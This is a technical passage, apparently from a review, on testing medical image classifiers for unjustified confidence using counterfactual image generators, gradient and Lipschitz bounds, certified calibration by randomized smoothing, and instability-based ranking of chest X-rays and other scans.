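The radiologists did better at naming cues. For some predictions of a mass, the video showed a port (a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) shrinking, which made the classifier's mistake obvious. One radiologist was sure that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because a chest tube was present. The heatmaps fit this suspicion, since they barely overlapped with the marked pneumothoraces. However, Cohen and colleagues think the 224 × 224 films were probably too coarse to show the edge of the lung.

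With a gradient probe, it is safer to ask readers about the films than about the classifier, because a radiologist who sees "pneumothorax, 0.93" and a persuasive video may come to trust the prediction whether or not it is right. Readers can instead compare two films, with the label and confidence hidden, and say which shows more evidence of pneumothorax. They can list the other differences afterwards.

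### StyleGAN directions

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In StyleGAN, a type of GAN, particular directions in the latent code often correspond to visible features. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) trained a StyleGAN and an encoder alongside a fixed classifier, using chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset.

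The EigenFind search starts from the eight directions along which the generator's code varies most. It moves a set of films along each direction, measures the average change in the classifier's logit, and tries the most influential directions until the predicted label flips. This assumes that a few directions cover the changes that affect the classifier's output. The search found a counterfactual image for 91 to 95% of the films, depending on the disease. It took five minutes, whereas an older algorithm that tested every coordinate separately took 12 hours. Once the generator is trained, the search needs only the classifier's scores.

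The search moved each of 10 films that the classifier had called healthy along the three strongest directions. Radiologists listed the main signs of three diseases, then looked for them in the altered films and found most of them. This helps explain the classifier's decisions but complicates using the search as a probe for overconfidence, because a classifier should become more confident when signs of disease appear.

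In one example, a pacemaker appeared as the classifier's prediction of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) rose. Atad and colleagues call the pacemaker a relevant indicator, but it is better described as a shortcut, because it suggests heart disease without being evidence that the heart is enlarged. It is unclear whether the shortcut arose because the classifier responds to pacemakers or because the generator learned to draw them alongside large hearts.

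*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) applies a similar method to eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Lang and Cole-Lewis first checked that the method found known signs, such as the spoke-like opacities of a cataract. It also found that thicker eyeliner was associated with lower predicted haemoglobin, probably because women wear more make-up and tend to have lower haemoglobin. In the images generated for a classifier that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, the collarbones shifted. Their position depends on whether the patient stands or lies in bed for the X-ray, and in this dataset the proportion of patients X-rayed in each position differed by race. A panel that included clinicians and social scientists interpreted the results, and Lang and Cole-Lewis do not claim that the images establish causes.

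### Diffusion models guided by a gradient

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) added noise to a retinal photograph for the first half of a 1,000-step process, then ran those steps backwards. At each reverse step, a classifier's gradient pushed the image towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty kept it close to the original.

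The ordinary classifier's gradient was often too weak to guide the diffusion model. When the target was diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), it produced barely noticeable lesions. Ilanchezian and colleagues had to combine it with the gradient of a second classifier, which was trained to resist small changes to the image and had lower balanced accuracy (74% against 81%). The images therefore partly reflect the second classifier as well as the one being tested. When the target was a healthy retina, the diffusion model removed lesions even with the ordinary classifier's weak guidance, so much of that change probably came from the diffusion model itself.

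The generated images were hard to tell from real photographs. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated photograph out of sets of three and succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 generated and 20 real photographs for retinopathy that needed referral, and were right about 78% of the generated photographs and 81% of the real ones. The second test somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it used only generated images that most participants had already taken for real. Still, where ophthalmologists agree that new lesions are present, a rise in the classifier's confidence does not indicate overconfidence.

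Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, tried to prevent this on everyday photographs. Their search raises

S = loss(f(x), y) + λ × similarity(x, name of y)

The first term rewards images that the classifier gets wrong, and the second rewards images that still match their intended class y. A separate model measures this match by comparing the image with text. On ImageNet, the classifiers got 68 to 72% of the generated images wrong.

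Some of these errors may be images that no longer show the intended class. Yu and colleagues' best evidence against this is that adding generated images to the training data improved accuracy, for example from 78.4% to 79.7% for one network on CIFAR-100. Badly wrong labels would probably have lowered accuracy. A medical version would need a similarity score that reliably recognises pneumothorax, and such a score could itself be used as the classifier.

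### CoRPA and a method without a generator

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) start from the written chest X-ray report instead of the image. They reduce each report to a list of 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "enlarged heart", and change some of them at random. They then add and remove sentences in the report to match the new list, and give the result to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that they had tuned on chest X-rays. The method uses no gradients and assumes that the generator draws what the report describes.

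Seven networks misclassified an average of 47% of the images when the changed concepts belonged to the original disease, and 88% when the change added signs of a second disease. The 88% figure is hard to interpret because a network counted as correct only if its top two labels were the original and the added disease. The networks also did little better than guess on the generated images overall, with mean AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 on real images. The networks may be fragile, or Stable Diffusion may often have failed to draw the findings. Generating images from the unaltered reports would help distinguish these explanations.

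CoRPA does not fit the evidence standard well. It generates a new film rather than altering the original, so a reader has no close pair to compare. Its success rate also counts every wrong label, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one opaque network to explain another, and dispense with the generator. Given an image that the classifier calls healthy, their method works as follows:

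1. Find the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up a minimal set of pixels that accounts for that prediction, much like a sufficient input subset.
3. Choose a small patch of the healthy image and move its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set.
4. If the label has not flipped by a set distance, try a larger patch.
5. Smooth the edges of the successful patch.

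This version used pixel sets that were both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. It flipped the label on 85% of brain MRI images and 67% of skin images within strict limits on visible change. The generative methods mostly needed larger changes. The GAN's images also resembled one another much more than the originals did, which suggests it had learned one stock alteration. A team can check its own generator for this by comparing the outputs with each other.

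Kelly and colleagues do not require the result to look like real disease, and they have not yet tested the images with clinicians. Not using a generator reduces the main confound but does not remove it, because a patch with brightness values from a real tumour may look like a tumour. Some of the starting images also contained tumours that the classifier had missed, so a higher prediction on those images would be correct.

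### Audits of COVID-19 and skin cancer classifiers

The most informative medical uses of counterfactual images are two audits led by DeGrave. In the first, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on the kind of data used to train many published COVID-19 classifiers. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. The networks reached AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on those from other sources.

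DeGrave and colleagues then trained GANs to make negative films look positive and the reverse. The GANs changed how opaque the lungs were, which is a real sign of COVID-19. They also added or removed annotations and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and altered the edges of the films. Because the GANs had learned how the collections differed rather than what the classifiers used, the researchers also edited real films. Giving a positive film the side marker from a negative one lowered its logit from 10.00 to 4.37, a much bigger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The probability fell only from 0.99995 to 0.987, so a check based on probabilities could easily have missed the shortcut.

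DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) conducted the second audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, on five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying skin scope. From each starting image, a generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing two generated images is a good safeguard because a distortion common to both cannot explain the difference in prediction.

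Two dermatologists reviewed the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which image was which. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed what differed. These are some of the cues they identified:

| Cue | Usual effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant |
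| Darker skin around the lesion | More malignant on ordinary photographs |
| Pinker image | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | More benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on photographs |
| More skin grooves | More benign for two classifiers |

Dermatologists also use the first two cues. Brown spots may reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma do not include them. A pink tint most likely comes from the lighting or the camera. To check this cue without a generator, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's average output by up to 0.17, towards benign, and moved another's towards malignant, as the counterfactual images had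 suggested.

The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant, so many of the generated changes included real evidence of malignancy alongside irrelevant cues. When a lesion gets darker and the skin around it gets smoother, it is impossible to tell from the pair alone how much each change affected the classifier's prediction.

### Telling drawn disease from unjustified confidence

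Suppose a latent search raises the classifier's probability of a collapsed lung in the fictional film from 0.62 on the reconstruction to 0.93, and a chest drain appears in the image. The classifier may be responding to the drain. But the generator was trained on films in which drains and collapsed lungs often occur together, so it may also have added the faint edge of a collapsed lung, which would justify the rise.

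The first check is a blinded reading. Radiologists should compare the altered film with the reconstruction rather than the original, because the blur of a generated image could reveal which film was altered. The rest of the reading can follow the specification. A realistic appearance is not enough, and *When expertise fails*, a study of generated images of the skin disease vitiligo, points out that the field lacks standard tests of whether synthetic images are biologically valid or merely plausible.

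The second check is to score both films with an independent classifier, preferably one trained at other hospitals and known to detect pneumothorax in patients without drains. The table shows how to read the two results together.

| Radiologists see more evidence | Second classifier's score rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The generator drew disease, so the rise is justified |
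| No | No | The rise is unsupported and specific to the tested classifier |
| No | Yes | A shared shortcut, a generator artefact, or disease too faint for the readers |
| Yes | No | The second classifier probably missed the disease |

The third row matters because classifiers often misclassify the same images. When Yu and colleagues generated photographs to mislead one ImageNet network, three others misclassified 39 to 43% of them. A second classifier's agreement should therefore never be enough by itself to overrule the radiologists.

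The generator needs its own controls. One is to move the code the same distance in random directions. If this also produces drains, they are weak evidence about the classifier. Another is to replace the classifier's weights with random ones and repeat the search. If the same drain still appears, it comes from the generator. Cohen and colleagues randomized the weights layer by layer, and their maps of the changes lost their resemblance to the originals faster than ordinary gradient heatmaps did, which is reassuring.

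If the suspected cue is easy to edit, the most direct check is to edit the original image without the generator. The team can paste in a drain from another film, away from the edge of the lung, and paste in a same-sized patch of ordinary tissue as a control. If the drain raises the logit by about as much as the latent search did and the control does not, the drain is enough to explain the rise found in the search.

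## Estimating how far confidence could move around an image

Even if the best search raises confidence on the fictional pneumothorax film only from 0.70 to 0.75 within a budget of 2/255, another image within that budget might still score 0.93. Ruling this out requires an upper bound on confidence over every image within the budget.

### Sensitivity at the image itself

The cheapest estimate uses the gradient at the starting image. If g is the confidence in the predicted label and the change δ has an L2 size of at most R, then for small R

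|g(x + δ) − g(x)| is at most about ‖∇g(x)‖₂ × R

In the linear pneumothorax classifier, the absolute weights are equal and add up to 300, so their L2 norm is 300/320, or 0.94. At a probability of 0.70, the gradient of the probability has a norm of 0.21 times that, or 0.20. Changing the image by an L2 distance of 0.1 could therefore move the confidence by about 0.02.

An L2 radius of 0.1 is tiny for a film of this size, because it lets about 650 of the 102,400 pixels change by one grey level. The smallest budget in the specification, 1/255, lets every pixel change by that much, which takes an L2 radius of 1.25.

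Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, measure how all the probabilities respond together. Their Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Σ p_c g_c g_cᵀ, summed over the diagnoses c, with g_c = ∇ log p_c

This matrix has a row and a column for each pixel, so for a 320 × 320 film it would have over ten billion entries. A small table of products between the class gradients has the same largest eigenvalue, λ, so computing λ takes only one gradient per diagnosis. For a small change of size R to the image, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new probabilities is at most about ½λR². The matching eigenvector is the direction in which the probabilities change fastest.

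With several diagnoses, the matrix also captures probability moving between diagnoses other than the most likely one. With only two, it reduces to p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ, where z is the difference between the logits, and the most sensitive direction is the gradient of z. The factor p(1 − p), which slows searches on the probability, also makes a very confident classifier look insensitive.

Sengupta and Anastasio tested the method on retinal scans, chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, and simulated brain MRI, replacing 1 to 3% of the pixels with noise. Their method separated the pixels that mattered to performance from those that didn't more sharply than six heatmap methods did. In the two-class tasks, the new map is the logit gradient multiplied by a single number, but the six methods did not include plain gradient maps, so it is unclear what the Fisher information adds there. Sengupta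 and Anastasio call their interpretation "strictly local" and warn that larger changes may not affect confidence in the order the eigenvalues suggest.

### What a true bound would require

A guarantee has to cover the steepest place in the whole ball of permitted images. The local Lipschitz constant does this. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, define it as the smallest number L for which

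|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L × ‖a − b‖₂, for all images a and b in the ball

If L is the largest gradient norm within distance R of an image, confidence can change by at most L × R within that distance. The gradient norm at the image itself may be smaller than L, so using it instead could underestimate the possible change.

Suppose a binary logistic classifier has a weight norm of 20 and gives an image a probability of 0.99. Within a radius of 0.1 around the image, the logit can fall by up to 2, from 4.60 to 2.60.

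| Calculation | Largest fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the image × radius | 0.020 |
| Actual fall | 0.059 |
| Largest gradient norm in the ball × radius | 0.129 |
| Largest gradient norm anywhere × radius | 0.500 |

The first figure is a third of the true value because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 0.99 and gets steeper as confidence falls. The last two are valid bounds, but both are much too high.

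For rises in confidence, the gradient overestimates the change instead. If the same classifier starts at 0.70, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.42, which would take the probability above 1, while the actual rise is 0.245. So for a logistic classifier, the gradient gives a cautious estimate of how much more confident a wrong answer can become, but it is a poor guide to whether confidence in a correct answer can collapse. In a deep network, the logit's gradient changes too, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Where rounding has reduced the gradient to zero, the estimated movement is zero, however unstable the classifier is.

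Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, so the computation can quickly become impractical as networks grow. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the usual compromises. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a bound that holds for all images but is typically very loose. Exact methods work only on small networks. The CLEVER method samples gradients around the image and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest, which is tighter but gives no formal guarantee.

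*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds curvature by using second derivatives at the centre as well as the gradient. It also uses limits on how fast both can change nearby, because otherwise the network could behave quite differently a short distance away.

Xu and Sivaranjani compute valid local bounds for feedforward networks that approach the gradient norm at the centre as the ball shrinks. The gradient is therefore a good estimate for a small enough ball, but it does not show how small the ball has to be.

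### How CalCErt bounds a bin

*CalCErt* applies the gradient estimate to the calibration error of one confidence bin. It works on an already trained classifier and takes one gradient per image:

1. Sort held-out labelled images into bins by confidence.
2. Compute the gradient norm of the confidence for each image.
3. Trim both edges of the bin by at least L × R, where L is the largest gradient norm among the images that remain. Their confidences should then stay in the bin when the images change.
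4. Calculate the bound from the remaining images.

Let A and P be the accuracy and mean confidence on the original images, and A(δ) and P(δ) the same quantities after the change. The triangle inequality gives

|A(δ) − P(δ)| ≤ |A(δ) − A| + |A − P| + |P − P(δ)|

The middle term is the ordinary calibration error of the bin. The last is at most L × R, because no single confidence moves further than that. For the first, the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the population average. With m images and an error level of α, the full bound is

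clean error + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L × R

Suppose the clean error is 0.05 and the bin holds 100 images. At the 5% level, the sampling term is 0.136. If the largest gradient norm is 0.8 and the radius is 0.1, the last term is 0.08. The bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.08 = 0.266, and sampling makes up about half of it. The sampling term would be 0.043 with 1,000 images and 0.43 with 10.

Sampling is a problem even when the images are unchanged. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples to guarantee an estimate of a classifier's calibration error to within about 0.02. This is harder than bounding the average error in one bin.

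Trimming 0.08 from each edge, as in this example, would leave nothing of a bin 0.10 wide. A bin from 0.80 to 1.00 would keep only the images with confidence between 0.88 and 0.92. This would exclude a film with a confidence of 0.99, although such films matter most in a check for overconfidence. A team could reasonably leave the top edge untrimmed, since confidence cannot exceed 1.

### Results on 11 medical tasks

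The researchers tested the bound on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical image datasets. They used three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18, and altered the images with random noise and four gradient searches, all at an L2 radius of 0.1. They calculated each bound on validation images and checked it on test images. Three tasks involving organs on CT served as examples of distribution shift because their training and test images differ.

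One baseline used the calibration error measured on noisy images as the bound, and the other used the error measured under the particular search. The table gives ranges across the five kinds of alteration. "Distance" is the average gap between the bound and the measured error, so a smaller distance means a tighter bound.

| Network and data | Bins within bound, *CalCErt* | Bins within bound, baselines | Distance, *CalCErt* | Distance, baselines |
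|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two smaller transformers, no shift | 0.90–0.99 | 0.34–0.48 | 0.32–0.50 | 0.11–0.32 |
| ResNet-18, no shift | 0.95–0.99 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.12–0.36 |
| ResNet-18, shift | 0.23–0.57 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.17–0.32 | 0.15–0.43 |

The baselines are easy to beat because each is a measured error with no margin added, so the test error should exceed it about half the time by chance. Adding the same sampling term to the baselines would show how much the gradient contributes.

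The bounds are also loose. A bound of 1 would hold in every bin but be uninformative. If a bin has a mean confidence of 0.95 and a measured error of 0.05, and the bound is 0.40 above that error, the bound allows accuracy as low as 0.50, so a hospital could hardly base a decision on it.

Under shift, at least 0.6 of the transformers' bins often stayed within the bound, with a best result of 0.93, compared with at most 0.43 for the baselines. ResNet-18 did much worse. Against PGD, only 0.23 of its bins stayed within the bound, fewer than the 0.27 for the baseline tested with PGD. The bounds look tighter on shifted data, but the researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the validation and test images and don't count it as an advantage.

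### Why the result is not a guarantee

Even without shift, the bound failed in about one bin in ten for the two smaller transformers under three of the four searches. A valid bound should have failed less often, because the error level was 5% and Hoeffding's inequality is usually conservative. Sparse test bins may explain some of the failures. The researchers also replaced the separate sampling terms with one global value because some bins had too few images. That value is too small for the sparsest bin unless it was set to suit that bin.

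A more basic problem is that L comes from the gradient at each original image. A footnote in the study calls this a first-order approximation, but the text describes the result as a certified guarantee. In the logistic example, using the gradient at the original image would have given a possible fall of 0.020 instead of 0.059.

The derivation also misuses the sampling term. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for chance in which patients entered the sample, but not for predictions that become wrong because someone altered the images. With a million images in the bin, the term would be about 0.001, yet the alterations could flip as large a share of the predicted labels as before.

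Suppose a breast ultrasound classifier gives each of 100 images a probability of 0.44 for benign, 0.42 for malignant and 0.14 for normal, and 44 of the 100 "benign" predictions are right. The calibration error on these clean images is zero. Moving slightly more than 0.01 of probability from benign to malignant flips the label and leaves confidence near 0.43. If a search does this to the 44 correct images, accuracy falls to zero and the calibration error rises to about 0.44. With L × R at 0.02, the bound would be only 0.156.

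This failure cannot happen in bins that lie entirely above 0.5. A label changes only where two diagnoses tie, and at a tie neither can have a probability above 0.5. So if the trimming kept every confidence inside such a bin, no label in it could flip, but that again requires a true Lipschitz constant.

The researchers describe the work as an exploratory first step and identify three limitations. Bins with few images produce loose bounds, and bins of equal size don't solve this because their edges are too close together. Local Lipschitz estimates can be so large that the bound is uninformative. The method certifies only calibration, so a classifier could stay well calibrated while misclassifying altered images.

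For the pneumothorax classifier, the team can use the estimate as a quick screen and test it against the team's own searches. If a search within radius R finds a change in a film's confidence larger than the gradient norm times R, the estimate is too low for that film, so the team can't claim that it is a guarantee.

### Certified calibration by randomized smoothing

Kumar, Levine and colleagues extended randomized smoothing from predicted labels to confidence in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), and Emde, Pinto and colleagues extended it to calibration in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). *CalCErt*, which came later, describes the method as guaranteeing only the predicted label.

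The method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the classifier's outputs. The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the two averages must be close, however erratic the network is. If the average confidence is p, then anywhere within an L2 radius R it stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.70, σ = 0.25 and R = 0.1, the range is 0.55 to 0.82. No change within that radius could turn this film into a false-confidence event at the 0.90 threshold. Kumar and colleagues also derive a tighter range from how the scores of the noisy copies are distributed.

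The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Emde and colleagues calculate the worst score these ranges allow by setting each right answer to its lowest permitted confidence and each wrong answer to its highest. This gives the exact maximum over the permitted confidences.

The worst-case ECE is harder to estimate because a small change can move a prediction into another bin, where errors may add up instead of cancelling. Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search for the changes that raise the ECE most. The solver found larger errors than two simpler methods, but it may still miss the worst case, so they call the result approximate. The ECE can never exceed the average of the largest possible gaps for each image, so a team that needs a proven upper limit can use that average.

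The table shows Emde and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that provably keep a correct label within the radius. "Calibration training" is the better result from two methods they developed to fine-tune the networks on images altered to worsen calibration.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found | Worst ECE found after calibration training |
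|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

These figures cover only images whose label provably stays the same within the radius, whether or not that label is correct. They leave out borderline images, where a small change could produce a new confident error. None of the datasets was medical.

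The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, so a hospital would have to use that classifier on patients instead of the original. It also holds only with high probability, because the average comes from a finite number of noisy copies. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image in their main tests. At that rate, the 400 films in the specification would require 40 million classifications. Their experiments took about 5,000 GPU hours, including 3,200 for smoothing.

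The noise may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, which could easily hide the faint edge of a small pneumothorax. The radius has to be 1.25 to cover a change of one grey level in every pixel of the film. At that radius, even with σ = 1, equal to the whole brightness range, the simple formula allows a confidence of 0.70 to move anywhere between 0.23 and 0.96.

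An approximation could reduce the amount of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally intensive certificate with a quick test, tuned on unlabelled images so that its average rate of false approvals stays below a chosen level. The guarantee does not hold separately for each class or group of patients, so the pneumothorax classifier's false approvals could all fall on films without a chest drain.

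## Whether probe results identify real diagnostic errors

Searches and bounds both describe altered images, but a hospital needs to know which of its own films the classifier will get wrong. A search could raise the classifier's confidence on all 400 films in the pneumothorax specification without identifying one misdiagnosed patient. Three claims are easy to confuse: that the search succeeds, that its results identify real images the classifier gets wrong, and that acting on those results prevents errors in use.

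The first claim has by far the best support. Obadinma and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues all produced large unjustified changes in confidence, though mostly on photographs. Evidence for the second claim is mixed, and little of it is medical. The third is the least tested, because studies that rank images for review usually only count the errors.

The second claim also requires a different kind of search. The search in the specification starts from labelled films, so it can use the labels to identify the wrong diagnosis. New films have no labels, so any ranking of them must rely on the images and the classifier's behaviour.

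### Ranking images by how easily the label flips

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, tested the second claim directly. They had a classifier that they could only query and a collection of unlabelled images, and they wanted a person to find as many unexpected errors as possible by labelling a few of them. They reasoned that if a tiny change can overturn a confident prediction, the prediction may rest on a superficial feature. Their method works as follows:

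1. For each image, find a small change that flips the predicted label. The search they used, called Boundary Attack, starts from a version that already gets a different label, such as a very noisy copy. It moves this version towards the original in random steps while keeping the label flipped.
2. Measure the average difference per pixel between the result and the original.
3. Fit a smooth curve that predicts this difference from the classifier's confidence.
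4. Subtract the predicted difference from the actual one to get the adversarial distance.
5. Have a person label the images with the lowest adversarial distances first.

Without the third step, the ranking would largely repeat the confidence scores, since predictions with low confidence usually flip more easily.

To score a ranking, Bennette and colleagues divide the number of errors found by the number that the classifier's confidence predicts:

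ratio = (errors found) / Σ (1 − confidence), summed over the reviewed images

If 20 reviewed images all have a confidence of 0.90, one would expect two errors. Finding eight would give a ratio of 4.

The experiments used three collections of photographs, and each classifier was deliberately given a weakness. The cat and dog classifier was trained without images of black cats. The face classifier was trained on colour photographs and tested on grey ones. The footwear classifier was trained for too long. Temperature scaling was then applied to all three. Each collection had 1,000 trials. Each trial drew 2,000 test images that the classifier had assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and simulated a person's labels for 50 of them.

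In the first 20 cat and dog images reviewed, the adversarial-distance ranking found four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence predicted. In the first 50, it found more than twice as many. Random review, review of the least confident predictions and two earlier search methods found errors at about the predicted rate. The adversarial-distance ranking also had the highest ratio of found to predicted errors on the other two collections, but the classifier was so overconfident on faces that even the other methods found nearly twice the predicted number.

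The first errors it found among the cat and dog images were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits a classifier trained without any black cats. A developer could use this pattern to correct the training data.

This is an early result on photographs, and the researchers had planted the faults. A confidence threshold of 0.65 also admits many predictions that a clinic would treat as uncertain. Reviewing the least confident predictions found more errors in total, because those predictions are wrong more often. Adversarial distance was better at finding errors that confidence did not predict, but this advantage shrank as the review went on. The study did not compare it with a ranking based on random changes, so any measure of instability might have worked as well.

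### What distance can add to confidence

For a linear classifier with one output, adversarial distance adds nothing. The smallest equal-sized change to every pixel that brings the film to the decision boundary is

distance = |z| / ‖w‖₁

A linear classifier uses the same weights w for every film, so two films with the same confidence have the same distance. In a deep network, the gradient replaces w and can vary between films, so their distances can differ. Suppose two films both have a confidence of 0.90, or a logit of 2.20. If the absolute derivatives add up to 300 for film A and 600 for film B, the label flips at about 1.9 grey levels for A and 0.9 for B. The ranking would put B above A, but B is not necessarily more likely to be wrong.

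This estimate takes one backward pass per film, whereas Boundary Attack needs many queries, so the ranking could require much less computation. Bennette and colleagues did not test a gradient version.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined the same question with mild changes that ignore the gradient. They rotated each image by 2°, brightened it, added noise, raised its contrast, blurred it and compressed it as a JPEG. They prove that if any change flips a label, then

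m ≤ √2 × ‖Δz‖₂

Here m is the margin on the original image and Δz is the list of changes in the logits. The classifier's ordinary output already gives m, so stability can add information only if the logits tend to change differently for right and wrong predictions that have the same original logits. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

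They also combined the results of the six changes into a consistency score:

consistency = ½ × (share of changes that keep the label) + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

The consistency score was worse than plain softmax confidence at detecting errors on three photograph collections and one collection of retinal scans. For a group of convolutional networks, its average AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. On the retinal scans, the figures were 0.693 and 0.778. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

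The results for confident predictions are the most relevant to probes. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, the consistency score had an AUC of 0.692 and the margin had an AUC of 0.773. The share of changes that kept the label was little better than chance on its own, with an AUC of 0.508. Each run had only about 15 errors in this range, but the study averaged over many runs.

Consistency did help when the confidence itself was corrupted. On photographs with added noise, its AUC for detecting errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring removed some of the noise, so predictions that changed after blurring were more often wrong. Combining consistency with confidence improved detection by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images.

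Consistency also distinguished images altered by a gradient search from the originals, with an AUC of 0.83 for a budget of 2/255, compared with 0.37 for confidence. This supports the first claim rather than the second, and suggests that the errors a search creates may differ from those that occur naturally. Predictions on the altered images tended to be unstable under mild changes, whereas many wrong predictions on the retinal scans were stable. One network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), which were rare in the training data but made up a quarter of the test set. Its wrong predictions on these scans were as stable as any others, so ranking images by how easily their labels flip could miss such errors completely.

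Kalita and Singh use the inequality to certify images. They measure how far the logits move on a set of unlabelled images, then certify new images whose margins exceed √2 times nearly all of those movements. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, this certified 23.2% of images, and at most 0.3% of images in any run were certified and then flipped. The classifier was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest. However, the method only selects images with large margins, so a confidence threshold could do the same. The certificate also covers only the six mild changes, so it does not protect against a gradient search.

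These results seem to conflict with those of Bennette and colleagues, who found that distance was informative at a given confidence. A search for the smallest label-changing perturbation may reveal weaknesses that mild, undirected changes miss. Alternatively, the planted faults may have made the errors unusually easy to find. Because the studies used different images, networks and kinds of change, comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

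### Unstable and unusual chest X-rays

Two studies of chest X-rays look for unreliable predictions without using gradients. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated each film by 15° and 30° in both directions. A separate network, RAD-DINO, turned the original and the four rotated films into lists of 768 features. The risk score is the total distance between the original list and the other four:

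s(x) = Σ ‖h(rotated x) − h(x)‖₂

Shu and colleagues used the scores to sort 42,918 test films from the public MIMIC-CXR collection into four groups, with boundaries set on validation films. They then tested three classifiers on pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. Recall was 25 to 30 percentage points lower in the least stable group than in the more stable groups, meaning the classifiers missed 25 to 30 more of every 100 diseased films.

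A gap of this size on real films is a better reason for review than a successful search on altered films. Still, the study does not show that the missed cases were confident errors. For one pneumothorax classifier, mean confidence rose from 0.770 in the most stable quarter of films to 0.900 in the least stable, but among films that showed a pneumothorax, mean confidence fell from 0.819 to 0.781. The overall rise came from films without a pneumothorax, where confidence in a negative result may be justified.

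The AUC was also higher in the least stable quarter, so the classifiers ranked those films well but the threshold was too high for them. A lower threshold for that group might recover many missed cases without extra review. Shu and colleagues adjusted the groups to the same disease prevalence and still found the gap in recall. This check rules out little, since recall counts only diseased films and should hardly depend on prevalence. Patients in the least stable quarter were about 11 years younger on average, so age may explain part of the difference.

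Shu and colleagues suggest automatically accepting the predictions in the two most stable groups. That would be risky because stable predictions can be wrong, as happened with the retinal scans. They also did not compare their score with confidence for the same number of reviewed films, and a hospital would need that comparison before using the score to choose cases.

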